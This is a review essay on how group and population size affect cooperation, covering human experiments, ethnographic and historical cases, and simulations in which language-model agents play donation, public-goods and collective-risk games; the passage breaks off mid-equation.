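When a shared project gains members, either each contributor's return on a contribution shrinks or the group's total return rises. Wu, Balliet and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation in Groups of Different Sizes*, tested both cases with 820 people in the United States, who played once, online, in groups of 4, 20 or 40. Each participant received 20 tokens and chose how many to contribute. In groups of four, each token contributed produced 1.6 tokens for the group, including 0.4 for the contributor. In some of the larger groups, the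 researchers kept the total at 1.6, which cut the contributor's return to 0.08 in groups of 20 and 0.04 in groups of 40. In others, they kept the contributor's return at 0.4, which raised the total to 8 and 16 respectively.

| Held fixed | Group size | Tokens lost by contributing all 20 | Tokens each member gains if everyone contributes | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | 4 | 12 | 12 | 13.6 |
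| Group's return | 20 | 18.4 | 12 | 11.0 |
| Group's return | 40 | 19.2 | 12 | 12.7 |
| Contributor's return | 20 | 12 | 140 | 14.1 |
| Contributor's return | 40 | 12 | 300 | 13.2 |

Among the larger groups, only the groups of 20 whose members' own return had shrunk differed significantly from the groups of four. People in them contributed less and also expected less of others. Wu and colleagues were surprised that groups of 40 did not contribute less too, and suggest that uncooperative people may have dropped out. But average contributions in groups of 40 did not differ significantly from those in groups of 20 either, so the apparent difference between the two sizes may be mostly chance.

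Other experiments have found that larger groups cooperate more when each contributor's own return stays fixed. In *Group size effect on cooperation in social dilemmas* (2014), groups of 40 contributed significantly more than groups of four. According to the published version, *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas*, contributors at both sizes got back half of what they gave, so the total return was ten times as high in the larger groups. The researchers also tested a different game, in which full cooperation was no more valuable in a larger group, and found that pairs cooperated more than groups of 11.

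Much of the disagreement about group size therefore comes from comparing different things. The relevant comparison depends on whether a project becomes more productive as more people take part.

The largest of these experiments had 1,000 places. *Large scale and information effects on cooperation in public good games* (Pereda, Tamarit and colleagues, 2019) compared one group of that size with one of 100. Every day for 14 days, participants received 10 points and decided how many to contribute. Each point contributed produced 10 for the group. For each point they gave, contributors got back 0.1 points in the smaller group and 0.01 in the larger. Average contributions in the two groups were indistinguishable. They began at a little under half of the 10 points, rose slightly for three days and then declined.

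This is good evidence that the number of other people alone does not discourage contributions. It is weaker evidence about incentives, because the loss on each point contributed was similar in the two groups, at 0.90 in the smaller and 0.99 in the larger. When the group's return on each point is fixed, most of the fall in the incentive to contribute happens well before a group reaches 100 people. Pereda and colleagues also ran the experiment only once with 1,000 people, so they could have missed a moderate effect of group size.

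Information had a clearer effect on individual behaviour. When participants in groups of 100 learned how many people had contributed each amount, but not the average, they split into two camps of similar size, one giving everything and the other nothing. The average contribution changed much less, so a stable average can hide the fact that half the members are free-riding on the other half.

*Group size effects and critical mass in public goods games* (Pereda, Capraro and Sánchez, 2019) reports a smaller experiment in which the same people played in groups of different sizes. About half never contributed at any size, and fewer than a tenth always did. The rest contributed slightly more often in larger groups. However, everyone started in a group of 40 and played in progressively smaller groups over several months, so people may instead have become less generous with time. They received no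 results until the end, which makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

None of these experiments tests direct reciprocity, because participants could not see what any particular person had done and respond to it.

### Punishment and partner choice in larger groups

In a further experiment with 1,132 people, Wu and colleagues kept the group's return at 1.6 and had participants contribute either all 20 tokens or none. Some contributed anonymously. Others knew that group members might see their decision and could then either fine them or choose partners for another task. A fine took three tokens from its target and one from the punisher. The prospect of fines and the prospect of partner choice each increased contributions, and Wu and colleagues conclude that both do so regardless of group size.

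For punishment, this conclusion is stronger than the data allow. The estimates imply that the prospect of fines raised the share of contributors from about 66% to 84% in groups of four, but only from 66% to 73% in groups of 40. The prospect of partner choice raised it to about 85% in the smaller groups and 83% in the larger ones. The weaker effect of punishment in the larger groups may be chance (p = 0.08), but a result this close to significance is poor evidence that size makes no difference.

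Participants also contributed only once, and even in groups of 40 they stated how they would punish just three other members. The experiment therefore measures how people respond to the threat of punishment, but not whether punishers would keep punishing if they faced dozens of offenders, the situation in which many evolutionary models of punishment fail.

### Repeated dilemmas with two to nine players

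Group size has a much stronger effect when people play repeatedly and can respond to one another. Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, had 142 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, a type of social dilemma like the donation game, in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. In the basic version, everyone earned 14 if all cooperated and 10 if all defected, while a lone defector earned 18 and a lone cooperator 6. These payoffs were the same at every group size, so sustaining cooperation required no more patience in a group of nine than in a pair. Players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment. They saw what share of the others were cooperating but not which ones, and each game ended at random after a minute on average.

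Cooperation fell steadily as groups grew, from 57.2% in pairs to 13.2% in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate more over the 21 games they played, but larger groups did not. Since the incentives to keep cooperating were equal across group sizes, Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to uncertainty about what others will do.

Their explanation assumes that each player either cooperates until somebody defects or defects from the start. If each of the other players has a 50% chance of cooperating, a player in a pair finds a cooperative partner half the time, but a player in a group of nine finds that all eight others cooperate only once in 256 times. With the basic payoffs, trying to cooperate in a pair is worthwhile even if the partner has only a 0.2% chance of cooperating. In a group of nine, each of the other eight needs a chance of about 45%. Groups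 of every size could thus sustain cooperation, but larger groups had much more trouble reaching it.

People do not always react to uncertainty about others as theory predicts. *Does Group Size Matter for Behavior in Online Trust Dilemmas?* reports that between 66% and 72% of participants cooperated in a coordination game like the stag hunt, with no clear trend across groups of 4 to 100. Such uncertainty may reduce cooperation more in games where each player also gains by defecting.

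Takezawa argued that reciprocity might survive in larger groups if people adjusted their contributions by degrees. Martínez-Martínez and Normann's results also count against this idea. Their players cooperated much less when they could choose any level between full cooperation and full defection. Too few of them raised their own level in the hope that others would follow.

These players could not talk to each other, identify a defector, or punish one without hurting everyone else. Most real groups can do at least one of these things, so the collapse of cooperation at four players can't be used to estimate how large a committee or work team can be and still cooperate.

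Cooperation can also fail in small groups whose members know each other and interact repeatedly. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (2026), in *Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, followed borrowers in Sierra Leone who took out loans as a group over five years. If a group did not repay in full, every member lost access to future credit. Cooperation still declined over the long term, and Sabin and colleagues attribute much of the decline to departures from rational behaviour that varied over time. In experiments in 134 Honduran villages, *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) found that some groups settled into lasting cooperation and others into lasting free-riding.

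### Strangers, memory and money

A population can also grow while people still interact in pairs. Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2013), in *Money and Trust among Strangers*, studied this case with 448 students in populations of 2, 4, 8 or 32. In every round the computer paired participants at random and gave one member of each pair the chance to help the other. A participant who helped gave up 6 points and the recipient gained 12. After each round there was a 93% chance of another. In populations of more than two, participants could not identify the people they had met, but they did learn how much the whole population had cooperated. This information was equally accurate at every population size.

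In *Cooperation among strangers with and without a monetary system*, Bigoni, Camera and Casari (2020) report that participants helped in 70.7% of encounters in fixed pairs and 49.1% in populations of 4. The rate was lower still in populations of 8 and 32. The chance of meeting the same person again in the next round fell from 100% in pairs to about 3% in the largest population. At every size, everyone could have cooperated in equilibrium by following a harsh rule to stop helping for good as soon as anybody refused to help.

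Anonymity was probably much of the problem in the populations of four. If participants had been able to recognise each other and had refused help only to those who had refused them, that threat would have deterred refusals in populations of up to about seven, by a rough calculation with the experiment's payoffs. This estimate fits another experiment that Bigoni and colleagues describe, in which groups of four playing a prisoner's dilemma in changing pairs cooperated 81.5% of the time when they could identify one another and less than 60% when they could not. *Onymity promotes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* also found significantly more cooperation in repeated dilemmas when players were not anonymous. Recognition would not have been enough in the population of 32, because partners met too rarely.

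Camera and colleagues then introduced tokens that had no value outside the game. People who needed help could offer a token for it, and the other person received the token only if they helped. Participants could ignore the tokens, but they soon began to demand them in return for help. Cooperation then stayed roughly constant as the population grew.

Tokens used in this way are money, and they can replace the memory of partners on which direct reciprocity depends. Someone who helps a stranger receives a token and can later spend it on help from a different stranger, who only needs to know that they can pay. Someone who never helps eventually runs out of tokens, so nobody has to remember past offences or join in a collective punishment.

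Bigoni, Camera and Casari (2020) found in *Money is more than memory* that money removed the incentive to free-ride, while a public record of past actions did not. Records that people had to pay for worked no better. In groups of four strangers, the cooperation rate was 48.2% without any records, 37.5% when people could pay to see a partner's record, and 49.4% when they could pay to make a partner's action public. The finding about money conflicts with how economists have often treated it, as a crude record of past conduct, because an actual record should then work at least as well.

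These results count against the view that cooperation among strangers depends mainly on information. People who can see a record of what a stranger did must still agree on how to respond, whereas a token suggests an obvious rule to both sides. Camera and Casari, in *The Coordination Value of Monetary Exchange*, found that trading with tokens made behaviour more predictable, which supports this explanation.

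Money also reduced generosity. When there were no tokens, participants gave help freely in 45.6% of cases, but once tokens existed, only 13.9% helped someone who had none to offer. A population that comes to rely on money may therefore cooperate less with people who cannot pay.

The tokens formed a simple institution that participants adopted without being told to, but did not have to build. The experimenters supplied a fixed number of tokens that nobody could forge, and the software prevented either side from taking what the other offered without giving something in return. Outside the laboratory, people have to secure both conditions themselves.

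### Whom people punish

The tokens made punishment unnecessary. When people do rely on punishment, the outcome depends heavily on whom they punish. To compare this across societies, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran the same experiment with 1,120 people, mostly students, in 16 cities. Participants played ten rounds in fixed groups of four and got back 0.4 of each token they contributed. After each round, they could punish another member, removing three of that member's tokens for each one they spent.

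In cities such as Boston and Copenhagen, participants directed nearly all their fines at people who had contributed less than themselves, and contributions were high. In others, including Athens and Muscat, participants also heavily fined people who had contributed as much as they had or more, and the option to punish did little to increase cooperation. This antisocial punishment was more common in societies where surveys found weaker norms of civic cooperation and less confidence in the rule of law.

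Group size cannot explain these differences, because every group had four members. The experiment shows that punishment can fail even in small groups, and that the models in which punishers target only defectors describe some societies much better than others. It cannot show why the societies differ, because with 16 cities, a correlation with the rule of law could mean that good institutions teach people to punish fairly, that fair-minded people build good institutions, or that something else produces both.

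Identity also affects who gets punished. In *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour*, Espín, Brañas-Garza and colleagues (2022) ran a one-round version in southern Spain with 320 people, who were either Gitanos (Spanish Roma) or members of the non-Gitano majority. In all-Gitano groups, members did not punish free-riders. In mixed groups, both Gitanos and non-Gitanos punished Gitano free-riders harshly. Simple favouritism towards insiders would have made Gitanos lenient in both settings. Espín and colleagues infer that Gitanos were protecting their group's identity in front of outsiders, while non-Gitanos were enforcing a norm of cooperation that applied to everyone.

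People who know each other well do use reputation. In *Evidence of direct and indirect reciprocity in network-structured economic games*, Redhead, Gervais and colleagues (2024) showed 496 people in four rural Colombian communities photographs of their neighbours. For each neighbour, participants could give money, take money or pay to reduce that neighbour's earnings. Neighbours with a reputation for generosity received more, and participants were more likely to take money from those with a reputation for selfishness and to punish them.

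Yet participants, whose choices were confidential, took money from 41% to 59% of the neighbours they could have taken it from. They punished no more than about 3%, although they could afford only a limited number of punishments. Familiarity alone did little to restrain people when nobody could see their choices. This supports the premise that the dispositions depend on visible conduct, and suggests that visibility may matter more than familiarity.

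### Individuals and groups

In *Human cooperation is strong among individuals but fragile between groups*, Van Lange and Bergmann (2026) review decades of psychological research and argue that the main divide lies between individuals and groups. People are often considerate towards individuals. When participants choose from, say, one red apple and two green ones, knowing that someone else will choose next, around 70% or more take a green apple so that the other person still has a choice. People also make larger sacrifices, and when dividing money in studies, most show some concern for joint or equal outcomes.

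Van Lange and Bergmann think cooperation is easier in pairs than in groups because a pair can rely on reciprocity, empathy and a sense of safety. They describe distrust between groups as self-reinforcing. People intuitively mistrust outsiders and so favour their own side, which gives the outsiders evidence for their own distrust. If the groups also have opposing interests and feel threatened, distrust can turn into hostility.

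The claim about pairs agrees with Martínez-Martínez and Normann's results. The claim about groups depends less on scale than it seems to, because it requires a boundary that people notice. It would apply to two rival villages but might not apply to a city of a million. It is a reason to expect trouble when a growing population divides into camps, but it doesn't cover large populations that stay undivided.

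### Turkana raiding parties

The strongest counterexample to the argument about scale comes from the Turkana, nomadic herders in north-western Kenya who have no central political authority. Sarah Mathew and Robert Boyd (2011) interviewed Turkana men about 88 recent raids on neighbouring peoples. Raiding parties typically consisted of several hundred warriors, most of whom were not close relatives and did not deal with one another daily. A raid is a social dilemma because warriors can die in it, and a man who hangs back during the fighting, or turns for home before it starts, leaves the danger to the others.

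Some men deserted or behaved like cowards, and their communities punished them. People criticised or shamed men for lesser offences. For serious ones, community members discussed the case and, if they agreed that the man deserved it, men of his own age group beat him or made him give up an animal. Turkana norms also forbid raids on other Turkana, so the rules of war benefit a population of about half a million at the expense of smaller groups within it.

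If this account of the Turkana is right, it refutes the strong claim that a readiness to punish does nothing for cooperation in large groups, and it shows that punishment can work at that scale without police, courts or chiefs. Hundreds of Turkana risk their lives together, which is a larger group and a greater risk than in the laboratory, where groups of four failed to cooperate for a minute over small sums of money.

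The disagreement between these findings is smaller than it looks from those numbers. Players in the laboratory could not identify defectors and had no shared rule for dealing with them. A Turkana warrior fights alongside at least some men who know him. The fighting group has hundreds of members, but a coward is judged and punished by a much smaller circle of people who will live with him for years. They share the work of punishing him, which is one of the conditions punishment needs to survive in larger groups. Turkana warfare is therefore an example of large-group cooperation with local enforcement, and it gives little reason to expect the same cooperation among hundreds of strangers who never meet again.

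The Turkana evidence also refutes the moderate claim, that large populations need institutions, only if an institution requires more organisation than the Turkana have. They have no officials or written records, but they do have rules about what counts as cowardice, a customary way of reaching a verdict and an age group whose members carry it out. This comes close to an institution in the sense of a set of rules with roles for applying them. The safest conclusion is that peers can sustain cooperation among hundreds without a central authority, provided they already agree on the rules and on who enforces them.

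The study relies on what people remembered and were willing to tell, and nobody can compare the same raids with and without punishment. Warriors may also fight for captured livestock or the respect of their peers. Nicolas Baumard and Pierre Liénard objected that the punishers may have been protecting themselves, since a coward endangers the men beside him. That would weaken the evidence that people punish on behalf of the whole group, but the punishment could still deter cowardice.

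### Kinship and moral systems

The economist Benjamin Enke published contrary evidence in 2019. He used ethnographic records of family structure and descent to measure how tightly extended families bound people together in pre-industrial societies, then compared these measures with the moral beliefs and behaviour of present-day populations.

Where kinship ties had been tight, people tended to value loyalty to their own group, take revenge on those who wronged them and feel shame before others. They also trusted insiders much more than outsiders. Where kinship ties had been loose, people were more likely to hold moral values that apply to everyone, to feel guilty even when nobody was watching and to punish those who had wronged a third person. The pattern appeared between countries, among ethnic groups within countries and among migrants, so differences in national government are unlikely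 to explain all of it.

These findings support the idea that some moral dispositions suit cooperation within a close circle and extend poorly beyond it. They also make the argument's conclusion less certain, because guilt, universal values and a readiness to punish on behalf of strangers are moral dispositions too. If these help large populations cooperate, people raised in different societies may bring different dispositions to large-scale cooperation, and only one version of human morality may fail to scale.

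Enke's evidence consists of correlations over long periods. Churches, states or farming practices may have both loosened family ties and changed moral values. Measures at this level also cannot show how doubling a particular group's size would affect cooperation within it.

### Merchants who could not watch each other

Medieval merchants faced the same problem as the participants in Camera and colleagues' experiments, but with far more at stake, because they had to trust people in distant cities with their goods. The economic historian Avner Greif studied letters by the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. A merchant in Egypt might send goods to an agent in Sicily and have no way to check the sale price the agent reported.

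According to Greif, the traders dealt with this by sharing news and acting as a coalition. If an agent cheated one merchant, none of the others would employ him. An agent who expected work from ten merchants therefore stood to lose ten times as much future business as he would if only his victim stopped hiring him. The other merchants also had a selfish reason to join the boycott, since an agent who expected no more work from the coalition had less reason to be honest with his next employer.

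Here reputation supported cooperation across a sea, without direct reciprocity between each pair of traders. But the coalition was a closed community with a common religion and language, and its members needed to know who belonged. The system extended cooperation over a greater distance more than it extended it to new people. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie dispute this account, arguing that the letters contain little evidence of collective boycotts and show the traders using courts. Greif rejects their interpretation. The surviving letters are too few and too incidental to settle how often each method worked.

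Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast proposed in 1990 that trade could expand further with the help of a judge who had no power to use force. Their model was inspired by the Champagne fairs of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, where merchants from many parts of Europe met. In the model, no trader meets the same partner twice. Before a deal, each trader can pay the judge to find out whether the partner has any unpaid judgments. If one cheats the other, the victim can pay to bring a complaint, and the judge decides what the cheat owes.

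Traders have a private reason to do their part at each step. They pay for the initial enquiry because only those who have made one can complain later. Victims complain because the damages are worth more than the fee. Cheats pay the damages because an unpaid judgment would drive away future partners. The system avoids second-order free-riding because nobody has to punish at a loss for the good of others. Each trader also needs to consult only one record instead of following gossip about thousands of people.

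The model also suggests why a record alone failed in the token experiments, since the judge in the model both supplies information and sets rules for how traders should use it. The model is much less secure as history. Edwards and Ogilvie point out that the rulers of Champagne provided public courts that had real power to enforce contracts, so private judges may have contributed little to the fairs' success. Milgrom, North and Weingast show that a record and a set of procedures could be enough to support trade among strangers, but they don't show that this ever happened.

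### Rules for shared resources

Better evidence that people can build such arrangements comes from the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that had sustained shared resources, some of them for centuries, without state control or division into private property. Many economists had assumed that users would ruin a shared resource without one or the other. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, no one could send more cows to the common summer pasture than they could feed through the winter, a limit that neighbours could easily check.

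Ostrom found eight features that long-lasting systems for managing shared resources tended to share. The resource and its group of users were clearly defined, and the rules fitted local conditions. Most people affected by the rules could help change them. The users, or people accountable to them, did the monitoring. Penalties started small and grew with repeated or serious offences, and users could settle disputes with little effort or expense. Governments left the users free to organise, and larger systems were made up of smaller ones.

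Several of these features make monitoring and punishment easier. When farmers take turns drawing water from a canal, the next in line has a strong reason to check that the current user stops on time, and can do so while waiting. A small fine for a first offence reminds people of the rule without starting a feud. Visibility also matters in its own right, according to *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons*, a review of research on shared resources. The review cites a real programme in which publishing participants' names recruited more people than offering a moderate payment.

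Ostrom's cases also help explain why punishment often goes wrong in the laboratory. Herrmann and colleagues gave strangers the power to fine anyone for any reason. Successful communities say in advance what counts as an offence and how large the penalty should be, which leaves less room to fine contributors. In experiments Ostrom published with James Walker and Roy Gardner in 1992, groups of eight that could talk and choose their own system of penalties did far better than groups that were only given the power to fine one another.

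The field cases cannot show that any one feature caused success, because communities with abundant resources or strong mutual trust may find it easier both to agree on rules and to survive. In 2010, Michael Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 later studies and found broad support for the eight features, but most of that evidence has the same weakness.

Ostrom also concentrated on resources that lay within one country and affected between 50 and 15,000 people, who depended on them heavily and often expected their children to do so too. The largest of these groups had far too many members for everyone to know one another, and they managed with little or no direction from the state. They wrote rules, appointed guards and kept small groups in charge of local matters, rather than relying on goodwill and resentment alone. The largest irrigation systems were federations, in which most farmers dealt with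 the neighbours on their own canal and left dealings between canals to representatives.

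## What happens when populations of AI agents grow

Researchers can copy an AI agent a thousand times, decide what each copy sees, and run the same society again with one feature changed. They can't do this with people, so simulated societies are the most direct way to test whether cooperation fails because a population is large or because its members lose information as it grows. In the simplest simulations, each agent follows a fixed rule. In others, a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, reads a prompt describing the situation and replies with a choice.

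### Reach and response

Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Predicting the Scale Limits of Social Mechanisms in Agent Societies*, try to predict how a mechanism such as gossip will fare in a large population before anyone pays to simulate one. A mechanism can change behaviour only through the decisions it reaches. If q(N) is the share of decisions it reaches in a population of N, and Δ(N) is the change it makes to each of them, its total effect is

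E(N) = Σ q(N) × Δ(N) + interactions.

The formula includes a sum because a mechanism may act by several routes, and the last term accounts for routes that strengthen or weaken one another. Researchers can often work out q from a simulation's code, but for language models they have to measure Δ by experiment.

In one of the simulations, agents with fixed rules play a donation game, and on average they are willing to give 65% of the time. When an agent refuses, its partner tells four others chosen at random, who remember the report for about ten rounds. An agent that has heard a report about its partner gives only a fifth as often, a drop of 52 percentage points. In a population of 10, agents had heard a report about their partner in 75% of decisions, so the formula predicts that gossip will reduce giving by 0.75 × 52, or 39 points, and it did. In a population of 1,000, they had heard one in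 only 1.3% of decisions, and giving fell by less than one point, even though agents reacted just as strongly to the reports they heard.

Wu and Xiao then replaced gossip with a public record that showed every refusal to everyone. The record reached about 93% of decisions and reduced giving by about 48 points, with little change as the population grew.

This is good evidence that whether a sanction survives in a large population depends on information, but not that public records make large populations cooperate, because the record made these agents much less cooperative. Their underlying willingness to give never changes, so sanctions cannot deter them from refusing. The record also counts refusing a known defector as an offence, so nearly everyone gets a bad reputation, and giving falls to about 17% of decisions. Wu and Xiao accept that whether a mechanism helps or harms is a separate question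 from whether it scales.

### How far gossip can stretch

The share of decisions that gossip reaches depends on how many agents hear each report, f, and how many rounds they remember it, τ. When that share is small, it is roughly the refusal rate × f × τ / (N − 1). In the example, this gives 0.35 × 4 × 10 / 999, or 1.4%, close to the 1.3% in the simulation.

Gossip should therefore fail at a population size proportional to f × τ. Wu and Xiao confirmed this in simulations where agents had unlimited memory. Doubling either the reach or the lifetime of reports doubled the population at which gossip failed, and two systems with different values of f and τ but the same product both failed at a population of about 63. If a population grows from a thousand to a million, each report has to reach a thousand times as many agents, or last a thousand times as long, to have the same effect.

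Their first test of this law failed. Agents could remember only 20 reports, and doubling f × τ raised the failure point by only about 18%, probably because new reports displaced old ones. If four reports arrive each round and an agent has room for 20, a report that would otherwise last ten rounds lasts only about three. But the successful test also used a different definition of failure, so it does not show that the memory limit caused the first test to fail. The law also leaves out gossip that listeners pass on. When Wu and Xiao had AI agents look for counterexamples to their method, one proposal was a cascade that spreads by itself and makes up for the shrinking reach of each message.

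### Repeated partners and shrinking penalties

Direct reciprocity failed at a much smaller population than gossip can support. Wu and Xiao simulated some agents that always refused to help and others that helped unless they remembered their partner refusing them. Partners changed at random over 50 rounds, agents remembered their last 20 encounters, and successful strategies spread. Cooperation collapsed between N = 20 and N = 40. By a rough calculation, the chance of remembering the current partner falls over that range from about a half to the threshold c/b, which was 1/3 in this simulation. Giving agents fixed partners restored cooperation.

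In a second simulation, agents on a ring interacted only with their two neighbours and copied the more successful one. Fixed neighbours thus kept cooperation from dying out as the population grew, though cooperators remained a minority at every size from 10 to 100,000.

The way reputation is calculated can have the same effect as losing contact. In another pair of simulations, agents refused to help partners whose reputation had fallen below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one version, each refusal lowered an agent's reputation by 0.15. In the other, the loss was 0.6 divided by N, as if a few complaints were averaged over the whole population. Reputations recovered by 0.02 per round in both. With 1,000 agents, the averaged loss is 0.0006 per refusal, far less than the recovery each round. The sanction's effect fell to zero in that version and stayed about the same in the other. A designer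 who scores agents by averaging complaints over all users could make this mistake unknowingly.

### What language models do with a bad report

Agents that follow fixed rules always respond to information about a partner, but language models may ignore it. To test this, Wu and Xiao asked models for single decisions in the donation game. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always gave when it knew nothing about its partner and never gave when a note reported that the partner had refused someone. The same note about a third party had no effect. Five of the six model configurations gave less often when the note was about their partner, although Claude Opus 4.8 still gave half the time. The exception was a DeepSeek model that always gave despite the report. The same model never gave when its reasoning mode, in which it works through a problem in text before answering, was switched on.

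Whether population size mattered depended on how the prompts worded the evidence. Some prompts stated only how many participants had complained about the partner, while others also gave that number as a percentage of the population. The table shows how often the DeepSeek model, with reasoning on, gave to a partner with five complaints.

| Population stated in the prompt | Number of complaints only | Number and percentage |
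|---|---|---|
| 40 | 17% | 30% |
| 200 | 25% | 75% |
| 1,000 | 17% | 79% |

The complaints were milder in the first column, so only comparisons within a column are fair. When prompts gave only the number, Wu and Xiao detected no effect of population size in any of the four models tested. When prompts added the percentage, population size affected both models tested. DeepSeek's model became gradually more lenient as the percentage fell, while Claude Sonnet 5 had a sharp threshold. It never gave to a partner with complaints from 25 of 40 participants, but it gave 96% of the time when the complaints came from 25 of 200.

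An agent needs to know what share of a partner's own encounters ended in refusal, which neither figure gives. An agent that has refused all five of its partners is a defector in a population of any size, but one that has refused five out of 500 probably isn't. Dividing refusals by the size of the whole population makes every offender look better as the population grows, much like the averaged reputation score.

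Wu and Xiao also ran a small society in which language models made the decisions, software passed on the reports, and one scripted agent always refused. With 8 agents, the reports led to ten sanctions, some against agents who had only been sanctioning others. With 64 agents, no report reached any of the 945 decisions. But the larger society still had only one defector, so only about 15 of those decisions can have concerned that agent. A society of 64 with eight defectors would be a fairer comparison.

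The scripted defector was necessary because language models in full games almost always gave until the final round, whatever the payoffs. Such a population has almost no defection to punish. We also can't learn much about reciprocity from its cooperation, since the agents would apparently have cooperated without reciprocity.

### Where the predictions failed

Wu and Xiao recorded a prediction for each of two models before testing how they responded to complaints expressed as percentages. DeepSeek's model followed the predicted curve. The prediction that population size would not affect Claude Sonnet 5 failed all four of their criteria, which led them to discover that model's threshold. For another researcher's model with limited memory, they predicted the right kind of collapse but at a population two to two and a half times too small. In all, they list twelve outcomes that failed, were inconclusive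 or exposed a badly chosen criterion.

Cooperation levels were also unstable. The rate of giving without information rose from about 60% to 93% within days, though the model name hadn't changed. The direction of a response was more reliable than its size, so the percentages here may already be out of date. The language-model results cover one kind of game and a limited set of wordings, and the researchers recorded their predictions internally, not with an independent registry. The method is therefore more useful for identifying which link will break than for predicting exactly when.

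### Hundreds of agents in one dilemma

In the examples so far, the population grew but agents still met in pairs. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead enlarged the group that shares one dilemma. They asked three language models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to write strategies in plain English and turn them into computer code. They requested "Collective" strategies in half the prompts, using words such as "altruistic", and "Selfish" strategies in the other half. The code then played without further calls to the model, which made groups of up to 256 practical.

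The strategies played three games of 20 rounds each. In the public goods game, each player receives an equal share of double the total contributions. In the collective-risk game, everyone receives 2 if at least half the group contributes 1, and nobody does otherwise. In the third game, players harvest a shared resource that regrows fully if everyone shows restraint but disappears for good if everyone takes the maximum at once.

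Willis and colleagues first mixed Collective and Selfish strategies from the same model in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256. In the resource game, groups consisting only of Claude's or GPT's Collective strategies did well at every size, so size alone did not prevent willing cooperators from cooperating. Gemini's did well in groups of four but achieved only half of the possible welfare in groups of 64. In both the collective-risk and resource games, Selfish majorities did more damage in larger groups.

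In the second experiment, each of 512 simulated users had a model and an attitude, Collective or Selfish. After their agents had played at least four games in random groups, users compared earnings with a random peer and were more likely to copy the peer's choice if the peer had earned more. The table shows the population after 2,000 rounds of imitation. Welfare is the total payoff on a scale from the worst possible (0%) to the best (100%).

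| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

The population had 512 members throughout, so this is an effect of group size (n), not population size (N). Much of it comes from the payoffs, because in all three games a selfish player bears less of the damage in a larger group. In the public goods game, the multiplier is fixed, so a contributor's own return shrinks as the group grows, here from 0.50 of each unit to 0.03. In the collective-risk game, if each of the others has an even chance of contributing, one more contribution decides whether the group reaches the threshold 38% of the time in a group of four and 10% of the time in a group of 64. In the resource game, when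 the resource is full and the other players show restraint, one greedy player reduces the next round's stock by 16% in a group of four but by less than 1% in a group of 64.

Random grouping adds to the problem because a group of four sometimes consists entirely of Collective users, whose high earnings attract imitators, but a group of 64 almost never does. Willis and colleagues suggest that this kind of group selection explains why cooperation partly survived in small groups.

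Anonymity makes both problems harder to solve. Players learn only how many others cooperated in the previous round, so they cannot refuse to help a particular defector or exclude them from the next group. By Sugaya and Wolitzky's theorem, aggregate signals of this kind fail to sustain cooperation in large groups.

The fixed strategies also limit how agents can adapt. They respond to what happens in a game, but agents cannot negotiate, write new rules or rethink a strategy that is going badly, whereas real agents can talk. Users cannot pass on a good strategy either, although real users share prompts and code. A user who copies a successful peer's model and attitude receives a new strategy at random from the same set, so an especially good defence against free-riders cannot spread.

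The low scores in groups of 64 are therefore a good reason to worry about anonymous agents that compete for a shared resource under fixed instructions, such as automated programs overloading a website. They do not show what would happen if agents could identify one another. The result was much the same when each agent played 16 games per generation, and larger groups still did worse than smaller ones when imitation was weaker or stronger. But the models were small and inexpensive, and they ran with little reasoning.

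### A larger population around the same table

Increasing N while keeping n fixed can have the opposite effect. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave five language models a different collective-risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If they contribute less than 120 in total, they all lose their remaining units with probability p. Everyone sees what each player has contributed.

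Huynh and colleagues used the results to calculate which model would spread if users copied those with higher payoffs. In a population of six, where everyone plays at the same table, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which tended to contribute nothing in the last round. At p = 0.9, groups formed under this selection reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% if models were chosen at random. In a population of 30 that formed random tables of six, selection at moderate and high risk favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which almost always contributed exactly its fair share. The switch from Qwen to Gemini occurred at a population of only seven or eight.

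An example explains the reversal. Suppose five players contribute their fair share of 20 each and the sixth skips the last round, contributing 18. The group misses its target by 2. At p = 0.9, the five can expect to keep 2 units each and the sixth 2.2. The sixth does badly but better than the other five, so in a population of six, the others will imitate it. In a larger population, players can also see and imitate members of groups where everyone contributed their fair share and kept 20. Murase, Hilbe and Baek found the same advantage of large populations in their model of reciprocity.

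This is a counterexample to the idea that populations of AI agents become more selfish as they grow, but it held only under some conditions. At low risk, Qwen3-235B won at both population sizes. The fair-share model also lost its advantage when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the candidates. Its success was fragile within groups too, since five Gemini players with one Qwen player reached the target in only 11 of 30 games.

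Four of the five models contributed about the same when p was zero and giving up units could protect nothing, so the cooperation was not a considered response to the danger either. Most of them largely stopped contributing once the prompt said that only their own payoff mattered. Cooperating by default does not depend on meeting the same partner again, so population growth need not weaken it, but a change of instructions can.

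### Agreement without a dilemma

Very large groups of language models can agree when there is no temptation to defect. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave each agent one of two meaningless labels, then repeatedly picked an agent, showed it the labels of all the others and asked which label it would support. The agents had no memory, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to agree. With the most capable models, groups of up to 1,000 agents still converged on a single label.

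For nearly every model, the chance of choosing the first label followed the same curve,

P = ½ × (tanh(βm) + 1),

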